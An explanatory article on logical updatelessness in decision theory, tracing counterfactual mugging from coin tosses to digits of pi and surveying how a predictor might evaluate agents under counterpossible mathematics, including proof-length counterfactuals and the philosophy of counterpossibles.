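# Logical updatelessness and counterfactual mugging on logical coins

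## What is counterfactual mugging, and what does it mean to be updateless?

Logical updatelessness is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation, even when what it has since learned makes that plan look like a mistake. Updatelessness originally concerned ordinary facts, such as which way a coin fell. Logical updatelessness would extend it to mathematical facts, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even, which an agent learns by calculating.

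Much of the discussion has taken place on the web forum LessWrong. An online chronology, *Timeline of decision theory*, traces it to two posts published five months apart in 2009, the forum's first year. One posed a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, and the other sketched a theory that solves it.

### The mugging

The puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is the customary name for a predictor, a party that works out what an agent would do and pays accordingly. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can tell what you would do even in a situation that never arises. Nothing else depends on whether you pay.

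Suppose for simplicity that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Before the toss, the two ways of dealing with Omega compare as follows.

| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For a payer, the last column is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, so anyone who heard the rules before the toss would want to be a payer. But you hear them after the coin has landed tails, when paying costs you $100 and brings in nothing.

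Nesov rules out some of the easier reasons for paying. The deal happens only once, so you can't justify giving up $100 by expecting to come out ahead over many tosses. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel universes, so you can't justify it by pointing to another you who collects the prize. The remaining question is whether a benefit you know you won't get can be a reason to pay. One reader answered in the comments by reversing the case. Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays on tails. You would then wish you were that sort of person, and before the toss, heads is exactly as likely as tails.

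A card game can have the same structure as counterfactual mugging without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes one in which Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. (Bob's own losses follow a rule that makes it best for him to state his honest belief.) Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob knows how Alice thinks. If she shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so whenever she draws a high one Bob will say 1 and she will lose a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card keeps Bob's probability at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. When Alice holds a low card, she is in the position of the person facing tails, because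 hiding it loses her 25 cents and the policy only benefits her when she draws a high card.

### Policies, priors and updating

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Pay if Omega asks" is a policy, and so is "never show a card". The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before making its observations, here one half each for heads and tails. *Updating* means revising those probabilities based on what the agent observes. Once the agent sees tails, the probability of heads drops to zero and the value of paying becomes 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100, a loss of $100.

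An agent that updates before choosing will refuse Omega. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it learns later. Let U be utility, E expected value and *o* the observation. The updating agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes E[U | *a*, *o*]. The updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximizes E[U | π], then performs π(*o*), the action that π assigns to *o*. It knows how the coin landed and uses that to look up its action, but it still weighs the possible outcomes by its prior.

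Choosing between policies is only part of the idea. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that *updateless* is the better word for it, because an agent could compare whole policies and still judge them by its updated beliefs. An agent that has seen tails and uses its current beliefs to compare "pay on tails" with "refuse on tails" expects −$100 from paying and $0 from refusing, so it refuses.

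An agent that stops updating but still chooses each action separately, instead of choosing a whole policy, goes wrong in a different way. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sees a coin toss and must then ask for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent chooses its answer to heads separately and suspects that it would ask for $10 on tails, it may ask for $10 on heads too. An agent that chooses the whole policy at once sees that asking for $20 either way is best.

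The theory behind that entry began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post that did not yet use the word "updateless". Dai treats the agent as an algorithm and the world as a program that calls it. In the program for counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. In one run, the coin lands one way and the predictor asks for the money. In the other, the coin lands the other way and the predictor pays $10,000 if it expects the algorithm to pay. The agent maximizes its average balance over the two runs. If it pays, the balances are $0 and $10,100, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, both are $100, so paying is better by Nesov's $4,950 on average. The agent still counts the other run after seeing the coin, because it can ignore a run only when its output makes no difference there, and here its output affects both.

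An updateless agent cannot do worse than an updating one, judged from the prior. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is because an agent that chooses among policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. The two agents act the same way in most everyday choices. They differ when something in the world responds to what the agent would have done under an observation it did not make.

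That argument depends heavily on what is in the prior, as another exchange under Nesov's post shows. A reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before learning which of the two you will meet, you give No-mega a probability of *q* and Omega the rest. The paying policy is then worth 4,950 × (1 − *q*) and the refusing policy 10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 0.33. Even after you meet Omega, your answer still depends on how likely No-mega seemed at the start. Nesov's puzzle avoids this because its prior is given, namely the rules of the game and a fair coin, but outside a puzzle nobody gives you the prior.

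### Wanting to be bound

An updating agent can recognise its own problem if it hears of the game in advance. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses. Even an updating agent will then pay on tails, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Omega foresees this, so the agent collects $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, the contract is worth $4,950 to the agent, which would pay any smaller fee to sign it. Once the coin shows tails, the same agent with the same preferences would pay $50 to cancel the contract.

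Decision theorists call an agent *reflectively consistent* if it would not want to replace its own decision procedure with another. The updating agent is not reflectively consistent, because if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. The updateless agent would have no reason to rewrite itself, because it already does what it would have committed to doing. This also matters for Nesov's version, in which you learn of the game and the toss at the same time and so have no chance to commit beforehand.

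How early the agent would have to bind itself depends on how it thinks about consequences. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it brings about, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what it is evidence for. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the agent. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal agent will commit to paying if it can do so before the scan. After the scan it will decline, even if the coin is still in the air, because nothing it does can change the scan. An evidential agent will normally commit at any time until it sees the coin. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make a similar point with a predictor that reads the agent's DNA at birth, so that a causal agent has no reason to commit at any time in its life. The phrase "what you would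 have committed to beforehand" is therefore ambiguous. In the rest of the discussion it means the policy that is best by the prior, assuming that the prediction depends on the policy.

An agent that updates can also have reason to pay if Omega predicts it by running a simulation so good that the agent cannot tell whether it is in it. Cooper and colleagues study this sort of reasoning for a wide class of problems with predictors. Applied to the mugging, the argument is roughly that if the coin landed tails, Omega is asking the real you for $100, and if it landed heads, Omega is running a simulated you to see whether to pay out. If you give each possibility a probability of one half, and the simulated you cares about the real one's money, paying is again worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100. The arithmetic matches because uncertainty about whether you are the simulation replaces the uncertainty about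 the coin that an updateless agent keeps. An updating agent that is sure it is the real one will keep its $100.

### Fixed facts that nobody has worked out

So far we have assigned probabilities to a coin flip, but we can also assign them to facts that aren't random, such as the digit of pi in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place, an example from Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. A person who has not computed this digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, and will sensibly give each a probability of about one tenth. Five of the ten are even, so "the digit is even" gets one half. This is called *logical uncertainty*, which means uncertainty about a statement that mathematics already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out.

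Mathematicians reason like this all the time. Before trying to divide a very large number *N* by anything, one can reasonably put the chance that it is prime at about 1 in ln *N*, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. Each small factor ruled out then raises that chance, so the reasoner learns by thinking alone.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Yuan lists the usual conditions on a coherent assignment of probabilities to statements. A tautology gets probability 1, provably equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Suppose the digit is even. A long enough computation would prove it, so "the digit is even" is provably equivalent to any tautology and must have probability 1 by the first two conditions. Assigning it one half violates these conditions,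 even though nobody could have done the computation. The theory describes only agents that are certain of every logical consequence of what they believe, an idealisation called *logical omniscience*.

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms are a standard foundation of expected utility theory, noted this problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He remarked that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win. Dai met the same problem when setting out the updateless theory, because an algorithm working out what follows from its own output is doing mathematics and will often be unsure of the answer. Dai called handling such uncertainty an open problem and, for the time being, assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply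 the probabilities.

There are two kinds of uncertainty, and one can be resolved by reasoning alone. Later in 2009, Nesov himself replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega has computed the digit, but you haven't, and you give even odds on its parity. If it is even, Omega will ask you for $100. If it is odd, Omega will pay you $10,000 if you would have paid on even. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation, as before. Then you calculate the digit, find that it is even, and Omega asks for the $100. Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd. Should an agent that pays in the coin case also pay in this one?

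## What changes when the coin is a digit of pi?

Nesov thought it should. Nesov's post uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, so Omega asks you for the $100. The puzzle is called *logical counterfactual mugging* (also "counterlogical mugging"), and a digit used in place of a coin toss is a *logical coin*.

The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5, and an odd digit is the winning side of the game. If Omega plays with that digit, it owes you $10,000 provided that you would have paid on an even one. Omega then has to find out what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even, although it is odd. Nesov suggests that Omega edit the part of your code that computes the digit and run the edited code.

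The post grew out of an argument in a comment thread. The other commenter agreed that an updateless agent should disregard what Omega tells it about the digit, just as it disregards the sight of a coin, but saw no reason for it to disregard its own calculations. Suppose you can't calculate the digit today but will be able to when Omega comes. You could plan to calculate it whenever Omega asks for money and to pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd, Omega will simulate you, the simulated you will find that it is odd and pay, and you will get $10,000. If the digit is even, you will find that out and keep your $100. Nesov replied that this plan won't win the prize, because Omega wants to know what you would do if the digit were even, and you would refuse. On this reading, you can win the prize only if you are logically updateless, meaning that you would pay even after calculating that the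 digit is even.

Nesov was more confident that the two puzzles are alike than that people should pay in either. The post challenged the idea that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not. Nesov later explained that what "could" happen is whatever an agent has to consider while it decides, and an agent that hasn't worked out the digit has to consider both parities. When a reader asked whether one should hand over the money, Nesov answered that an AI acting on human preferences should, and that a human most likely should too. Nesov was less sure about humans because a person who learns that the digit is even may stop caring about the odd case, and paying would then satisfy none of their preferences. Nesov had first favored paying, then refusing, and ended up unsure about human brains but willing to trust the theory for the time being.

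### Is a digit really like a coin?

One reader of a later discussion imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world, which you can open once you solve a certain mathematical problem. Until then you know neither the fact nor the solution, and the two kinds of ignorance feel the same. If you would bet at even odds on one, it is hard to see why you wouldn't on the other. Another reader asked how calculating an unknown digit differs from waiting for a coin to land.

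A third contributor thought the two cases differed in what the agent learns. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees the coin land tails, it learns which world it is in, but the world where the coin landed heads stays in the collection, so the policy of paying is still worth $4,950. When it calculates that a digit of pi is even, it learns that the worlds with an odd digit should never have been in the collection. If it removes them, the policy is worth −$100. The agent now has two valuations of the same policy, one from before the calculation and one from after. The contributor didn't know how to balance them in general, but leaned towards refusing to pay in this puzzle.

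### From a distant digit to 1 = 1

How natural it seems to pay depends largely on how hard the digit is to calculate. You have no hope of calculating the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, for example. If Omega tells you that it is even and asks for $100, you have only Omega's word for it, as you might for a coin that landed behind a screen. You gave even odds beforehand and have done no mathematics since. Anyone who would pay on the coin has the same reasons to pay here, and ordinary updatelessness is enough, because hearing Omega's report is an observation.

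At the other extreme, suppose Omega says it would have given you $10,000 if 1 were not equal to 1, provided that you would pay $100 given that 1 = 1. Most people would keep their money. You assigned the prize zero probability from the start, so even by your prior the policy of paying is worth −$100. You would not have wanted to commit to paying in advance either, because you would already have known that you would lose.

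The LessWrong user cousin_it draws this contrast in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A "stupid" agent, which can't compute the logical coin, should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent, which finds the outcome as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. Both agents may face the same digit. A person with only a pencil and an afternoon couldn't compute the 10,000th digit of pi, but a powerful enough reasoner might know it immediately.

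The difficult case lies between them, where the agent can compute the digit but hasn't yet done so. Anyone with a computer is in this position with the 10,000th digit. The usual advice would be to compute the digit before paying, and an agent that does so will learn that it is 8 and refuse. But before running the program, the agent gave even odds, and by those odds it would rather be an agent that pays. The two verdicts therefore apply to the same agent, before and after the computation.

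The notes favor paying, because a stupid agent asked to write a smart one would want the smart one to pay, so a smart agent that refuses is in some sense not reflectively consistent. cousin_it suggests that an agent following the right decision theory would avoid calculating certain things and would act on a *logical prior*, a set of weights on mathematical possibilities, inherited from creators who could not do the calculation. Even a smart agent that finds the digit obvious should then pay if its creators were unsure about it. Refusing remains the natural answer for an agent with no such history, or for a fact like 1 = 1 that its creators also knew.

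A reader had already asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. Nesov was willing to extend the idea to such facts but conceded that it becomes much harder to carry out. An agent uses the fact that 1 is odd throughout the rest of what it knows, unlike the value of one remote digit of pi.

The value of paying depends on which stage of the agent's thinking supplies the probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the digit is odd, the policy of paying is worth 10,000 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent that has run an unreliable program and is 98% sure that the digit is even would still value the policy at $102. It would reject the policy only once it was almost certain that the digit was even, as it would be after finishing the calculation.

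One could therefore fix the policy early, before the agent has done much thinking. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski finds that an agent built this way pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute at that early stage. To make it pay on easier digits too, you have to fix the policy even earlier, and then, as Demski puts it, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". A reasoner that has not yet computed the tenth digit of pi may also be unsure of much simple arithmetic, and it will choose a policy that takes all of those false possibilities into account.

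### A straight bet on the same digit

An agent that pays in the mugging would be easy to build if it never had to compute digits of pi, but computing them can be useful. Suppose a stranger offers you a bet: you win $10,000 if the 10,000th digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even. The stakes are the same as in the mugging, but nobody is predicting you, and you can accept or decline the bet. You also have a computer that can calculate the digit with almost no effort. The table gives the average result for each game, calculated using the even odds you assigned at the start.

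| | Straight bet | Logical counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Agree without using the digit | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Calculate, then agree only if the digit is odd | +$5,000 | $0 |

In the straight bet, calculating the digit first gains you $50 on average, because it saves you $100 half the time and never loses you the prize. In the mugging, the prize depends on what you would do if the digit were even, so an agent that calculates first and refuses to pay on even also loses the prize, and ends up $4,950 worse off on average than one that pays.

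The two games are easy to confuse. A reader of the workshop notes asked why a stupid agent would ever want its smart successor to pay, when the successor could calculate the digit and make the winning choice. cousin_it replied that the reader was describing a bet, in which the agent should use the calculator. In the mugging, cousin_it thought the right decision was not to use it, but acknowledged that other people might have different intuitions and admitted to being "sort of an outlier" in following updateless reasoning that far.

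These games give two tests for any proposed theory of logical updatelessness. The agent should pay in the mugging even when it could compute the digit, and it should compute the same digit before it takes a straight bet. Hardly anyone would dispute the second test. The first is more contentious, since someone who thinks a calculation should settle the matter will regard refusing as correct. The simplest designs each fail one of the tests. An agent that updates on everything it calculates does well in the bet but refuses to pay Omega. An agent that always keeps even odds on the digit pays Omega, but it also takes the straight bet without computing the digit. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, cousin_it reports that a design that gave equal weight to the digit being even and its being odd had this second problem, and needed a further change to pass both tests.

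The problem gets harder if both offers come on the same day. Suppose you calculate the digit for the stranger's bet, find that it is 8 and decline. When Omega arrives an hour later, you already know the answer. Unless you had arranged to forget the digit after the bet, you have to choose as you would have if you didn't know it was even. An agent that sometimes needs the answer therefore can't just refuse to calculate, but must be able to use a result for one decision and leave it out of another.

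### Who chose the digit?

Digits of pi have another drawback that a fair coin does not. A reader pointed out to Nesov that Omega might have known the 10,000th digit beforehand, which would let it reliably take your money. It could skip the 10,001st digit, where it might owe you $10,000, and come to you with the 10,000th. Next week it could come back with another digit that it knows to be even. After a hundred visits you would be $10,000 poorer, and Omega would never have lied, because it would be true each time that you would have won if the digit had been odd.

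An updateless agent can avoid this. Even odds are reasonable when somebody picks the digit without regard to its parity, but a greedy predictor will bring you only even digits. If you take account of how Omega chooses, your prior probability of winning the prize is zero and you should refuse. If you don't know whether Omega is greedy, the right choice depends on how often you expect fair and rigged games. One fair game is worth $4,950 to a payer, so fifty rigged games wipe out the gain, and a greedy predictor has an incentive to keep returning to someone who pays.

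Nesov's answer was that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit, and that Omega isn't trying to win. People have since suggested several ways to make sure of this:

- Omega can draw the position of the digit at random. Nesov mentions this version in the original post, as one in which the draw corresponds exactly to a coin toss.
- You can supply the position yourself, by naming a number before you know what game you are going to play. Omega then can't pick an even digit, and you can't pick an odd one.
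- Omega can toss a physical coin to decide whether "odd" or "even" will be the losing result. It then makes no difference whether Omega knew the digit.

Random draws and coin tosses make the game fair, but they also remove much of what was new about it. Suppose Omega draws either 10,000 or 10,001 with equal chances. Before the draw, even someone who knows every digit of pi gives even odds on losing, because either number could come up. Such a person can pay for the same reason as in the original mugging, without caring about mathematically impossible cases. The same applies when a coin decides which parity loses. The reader who proposed that version was happy to keep paying even when the digit was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, which is understandable because the coin could have landed the other way.

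The puzzle stays about mathematics only if nobody drew the digit at random or chose it for its parity. The same reader accepted that this is possible, and would treat even the tenth digit of pi as random if you could verify that someone picked that position only because people have ten fingers. The 10,000th digit works if Omega chose that position because 10,000 is a round number and looked up the digit afterwards. If you knew from the start that Omega would use only that position, your odds are even only because you haven't calculated the digit.

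Someone else in the discussion proposed a world in which Omega is built to use the millionth digit. The reader replied that one would then have to ask where that world came from. If a second Omega designed it, that Omega might have looked up the digit first, so the bet could still be rigged. If the world came from the laws of physics, the reader was willing to treat the digit like an ordinary coin toss, but doubted that the laws of physics would ever require anyone to accept a bargain conditional on 2 + 2 = 5.

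## How can a predictor work out what an agent would do if mathematics were different?

With a coin, the predictor's task is clear. An agent's program takes in observations and returns an action, so Omega can give it the observation "tails" and see whether it pays, even if the coin landed heads. With a digit of pi, there may be no observation to change, because the agent can calculate the digit itself. Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and you always check such digits. Omega has to work out whether you would have paid if the digit had been even and you had confirmed that it was, but checking would have shown you that it was odd.

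The commenter jacobt raised this difficulty under cousin_it's post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) and concluded that the puzzle isn't well defined. Another participant agreed that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

Omega can't get the answer by assuming that the digit is even and seeing what follows, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the digit is even, then "the digit is even or you pay" is true, because its first half is true. But arithmetic proves that the digit isn't even, so the second half must be true, and you pay. The same steps with "refuse" in place of "pay" prove that you refuse. To get a single answer, Omega has to suspend some of mathematics and keep the rest. Soares and Fallenstein ask exactly which laws of logic would fail in such a case and how the failure would affect other statements,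 and they are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

### Editing the agent's program

Nesov's proposal was that Omega should alter the agent instead of altering mathematics. Take an agent that pays only if the digit is odd. Its program contains a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the *n*th digit, and a line that uses the result:

`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")`

When *n* is 10,001, Pi(n) returns 5, Is_Odd returns "true" and the program pays. Omega wants to know about the even case, so it replaces the whole expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with the value "false" and runs the result:

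`if false then Give("$100")`

The edited program never pays, so this agent doesn't get the $10,000. An agent whose program simply pays when Omega asks has no such expression to replace, so it pays with or without the edit and gets the $10,000.

A reader asked what Omega would do with an agent that pays if it can prove a contradiction. If Omega had to imagine a world where 5 is even, that agent would find a contradiction there and pay. Nesov answered that the edit adds no contradiction, because Omega only replaces the expression Pi(10000) in the program with a number such as 7. Omega then runs the edited program under ordinary arithmetic.

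Finding what to edit is harder. In a program for the original mugging, the coin is a single variable, but the parity of a digit is the result of a calculation, which might be hidden in obscure machine code and never appear as a separate expression. Nesov thought that Omega would be able to use the question to find the part to change, because an agent that understands a question about the *n*th digit must represent that digit somehow. Omega would then edit that representation.

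Another reader asked what 13 × 3 is if 3 × 3 is 8. The answer depends on how you multiply. Someone multiplying in decimal on paper would write down 8 for 3 × 3, then 3 for 1 × 3, and get 38. But the reader pointed out that you might be multiplying in binary, where 13 is 1101 and 3 is 11. You would then add 1101 to 11010 and get 100111, which is 39. You never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9, so changing it doesn't change the answer. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", because on this approach the question only makes sense for a particular step in a particular procedure.

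Dai was more sceptical, arguing that, given your source code, there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. Omega's answer has to be more or less arbitrary and will depend on how Omega's program works. If you knew that program and the prize were large enough, you would rewrite yourself so that Omega reached the answer that wins you the prize. No decision procedure could then be reflectively consistent across all such problems, because for each procedure some Omega would give the agent using it a reason to change it.

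Nesov thought the two facts differed only in degree, and that changing whether 1 is odd would make the edit difficult and unintuitive but still meaningful. But Nesov accepted that the result depends heavily on how Omega interprets the question. This concedes much of Dai's argument, since two predictors that interpret the question differently could disagree about the same agent.

Dai also noticed that editing gives an agent a reason to pay that doesn't depend on impossible worlds. If you have just calculated that the digit is even, you may be the real you, or an edited copy whose answer will decide whether the real you gets the prize. You therefore have the same reason to pay as someone who might be Omega's simulation in the original mugging. You can be certain that a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise and still pay, because you doubt whether your own program is intact. Dai hadn't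 worked out the details. The argument fails if you can tell that Omega has edited you, for instance by calculating the digit in a second way that Omega overlooked.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

In 2018 a contributor to the Alignment Forum used this weakness to argue that the problem is unfair. Suppose two agents have each calculated the 10,001st digit and are 99.9% sure that it is odd. Both follow the same rule: they pay if the policy of paying has a positive expected value by their current beliefs. They differ only in how they calculate the digit. Omega can recognise and edit the transparent agent's calculation, but the edit misses the obscure agent's.

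After Omega's edit, the transparent agent is 99.9% sure the digit is even. It values the policy of paying at 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100, or about −$90, and refuses. The obscure agent still thinks the digit is odd, values the same policy at about $9,990, and pays. So Omega gives $10,000 to the obscure agent and nothing to the transparent one. Yet if the digit really were one of the even ones, both agents would calculate it correctly and refuse to pay.

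The contributor complained that Omega rewards the way an agent thinks instead of what it does. On this view, Omega tampers with the agent's beliefs and then holds it responsible for the result. It is as if someone simulated a version of you that was convinced the moon was about to hit the Earth, then made decisions about you based on that version's behavior, which you probably can't control.

Omega could try to edit more thoroughly, but an agent might calculate the digit by several methods at once, including encrypted calculations, estimates from random sampling, and programs that report an error if anyone has altered them. (The contributor had in mind universal inductors, idealised reasoners that draw on every efficient method of calculation.) To deceive such an agent about one digit, Omega would have to falsify the facts those methods rely on, then the facts behind those, and so on until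 it had changed all of mathematics. Some edits make no sense. For example, if an agent uses a standard matrix operation to choose its policy, there is nothing it would choose if that operation did not exist.

An agent that pays without consulting the digit avoids the unfairness, because editing its calculation doesn't change its answer. But another agent does better. The table compares the three agents using even odds for the digit, before anyone has calculated it.

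| Agent | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates, and the edit works | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculates, and the edit misses | +$10,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |
| Pays without using the digit | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

The best plan against an Omega that edits programs is therefore to hide your calculation of the digit, as one would expect from Dai's objection. Paying regardless of the digit is best only if Omega can find every place where you calculate it.

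### False reports and early predictions

Omega can avoid editing the agent by asking what it would do if Omega *told* it that the digit was even. Dai observed that this question has an objective answer. Omega can run the agent's program, unaltered, with that report as its input. jacobt likewise thought the puzzle well defined for an agent that doesn't verify the digit, since Omega can lie to it. Such an agent needs only ordinary updatelessness to pay, as with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

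An agent that checks the digit can exploit the lie. If Omega reports an even digit and the agent calculates an odd one, the agent can conclude that it is in Omega's test and agree to pay without ever losing the money. The plan that Nesov rejected, to calculate first and pay only if the digit is odd, therefore succeeds here and is worth $5,000 on average. The false report gives Omega a clear question, but the test no longer shows whether an agent would disregard its own arithmetic.

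A reader of the 2018 post proposed a version that needs neither edits nor lies. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about the digit today but everybody will be able to calculate it tomorrow. Today Omega estimates the probability, *q*, that you will pay $1 tomorrow given that the digit is even. Tomorrow, if the digit is odd, Omega gives you $10 with probability *q*. If it is even, you may pay Omega $1 or refuse. (The reader had odd and even the other way round.)

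Omega's estimate is an ordinary conditional probability:

*q* = P(the digit is even and you pay) ÷ P(the digit is even)

Today the denominator is one half, so the estimate is defined. Once Omega has calculated that the digit is odd, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined, so Omega has to make its prediction early. If Omega is certain that you will pay, the arrangement is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 to you today. If it is certain that you will refuse, the arrangement is worth nothing. So today you want to be someone who pays, even though you will be able to prove that the digit is even if Omega asks you for the dollar tomorrow.

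This version answers the objection that the problem must involve tampering with an agent's mind. It doesn't defend Nesov's version, where Omega already knows the digit when it predicts.

### Choosing the shorter proof

A predictor that knows the digit could try to compare the lengths of proofs. Assuming that an odd digit is even lets Omega prove both that you would pay and that you would refuse, but one proof may be much shorter. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega should believe the conclusion with the shorter proof.

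Suppose your program pays whenever Omega asks. By reading it, Omega can prove in a few lines that you would pay if the digit were even. To prove that you would refuse if it were even, Omega has to calculate the digit, show that it is odd and derive a contradiction from the assumption that it is even, which takes far longer if the digit is the millionth. Now suppose your program calculates the digit and refuses if it is even. Omega can quickly prove that you would refuse if the digit were even, without calculating it, while the proof that you would pay is long because it requires the calculation. The rule gives the intended answer in both cases.

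Another participant asked what would happen if there were a very short proof that the digit is odd. The proofs that go through a contradiction would then be short too, and you might be unable to arrange for an even shorter proof that you would pay. It seems wrong to lose the prize because of that. One reply was that a logical coin should by its nature be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. This reasonable restriction on the puzzle rules out coins like 1 = 1, but it leaves the rule unable to handle easy facts. Another suggestion was to let Omega start from some theorems that add nothing to the length of a proof. The answer would then depend on which theorems Omega started from.

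Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, later proposed a general form of the idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", then B is what would happen if A were true. Most people there expected the conjecture to be false, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture" after many attempts to refute it failed.

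*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refuted the conjecture. An agent can choose action 2, which pays 5, or action 1, which pays 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The axioms are consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. But the agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that action 1 pays 10. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so the agent finds no proof and takes action 2.

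The axioms prove that the agent would have received 0 for action 1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. The axioms must then be consistent, because otherwise the agent would get 0. Its search for a proof must also have succeeded, because otherwise it would not have taken action 1. These two facts imply that the axioms remain consistent when the supposition is added to them. The axioms and the supposition together would therefore prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless they are inconsistent. So the axioms refute the supposition.

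If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length *n*, the number of steps in this argument grows with the logarithm of *n*. Any proof that action 1 pays 10 must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it. The misleading proof can therefore be shorter by as large a margin as you like.

The mistake in the counterexample is the step from "the agent took action 1" to "its search succeeded". That step is logically valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. When we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we normally leave the causes of the action alone and follow its effects. In a causal diagram, we do this by cutting the links between an event and its causes, but nobody had a good equivalent for logic. The example concerns an action instead of a digit, but nothing prevents a predictor that relies on short proofs from reasoning backwards in the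 same way.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried a revised version of the conjecture, but a counterexample refuted that too. *Counterfactual Induction* instead presented an algorithm that uses proof length to give well-defined answers about impossible worlds. That would give Omega a definite procedure, but a definite procedure can still give answers that look wrong, as the case of the two actions shows.

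### What philosophers say about impossible conditions

Philosophers call a conditional such as "if the 10,001st digit of pi were even, you would pay" a *counterpossible*, because its condition could not have been true. They have argued for decades about whether such conditionals can be false.

On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. To judge whether a train would have been late without last night's snow, you consider the worlds without that snow that are otherwise most similar to ours. If A is impossible, there are no possible worlds where A is true, and so none where A is true and B is false, which makes the conditional true whatever B is. Philosophers who accept this result are called *vacuists*.

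If vacuism is taken literally, the mugging gives nobody a reason to pay. When the digit is odd, it is trivially true that everybody would have paid if it had been even, so Omega owes everybody the prize, including people who would never pay. Those people average $5,000, while people who pay average $4,950. It is also trivially true that everybody would have refused, so if Omega withheld the prize from anyone who would have refused, nobody would get it. A vacuist can still make sense of an Omega that edits programs or gives false reports, because those things can happen, but that Omega is no longer working out what an agent would do if mathematics were different.

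Many people find vacuism hard to believe because of examples such as one from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, which *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) discusses. It seems obvious that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared, since they would never have heard of it. On the vacuist account, it is also true that they would have cared.

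In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson defends the standard account and attributes such impressions to a fallible rule of thumb. When people accept "if A, then B", they automatically reject "if A, then not-B". The rule usually works, but it misleads them when A is impossible. If he is right, it is the same kind of mistake to feel that you would either pay or refuse, but not both, if the digit were even. Berto and colleagues reply with "if it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". Both seem false. Williamson's rule can lead someone to reject one of them only after accepting the other, so it cannot explain why people reject both.

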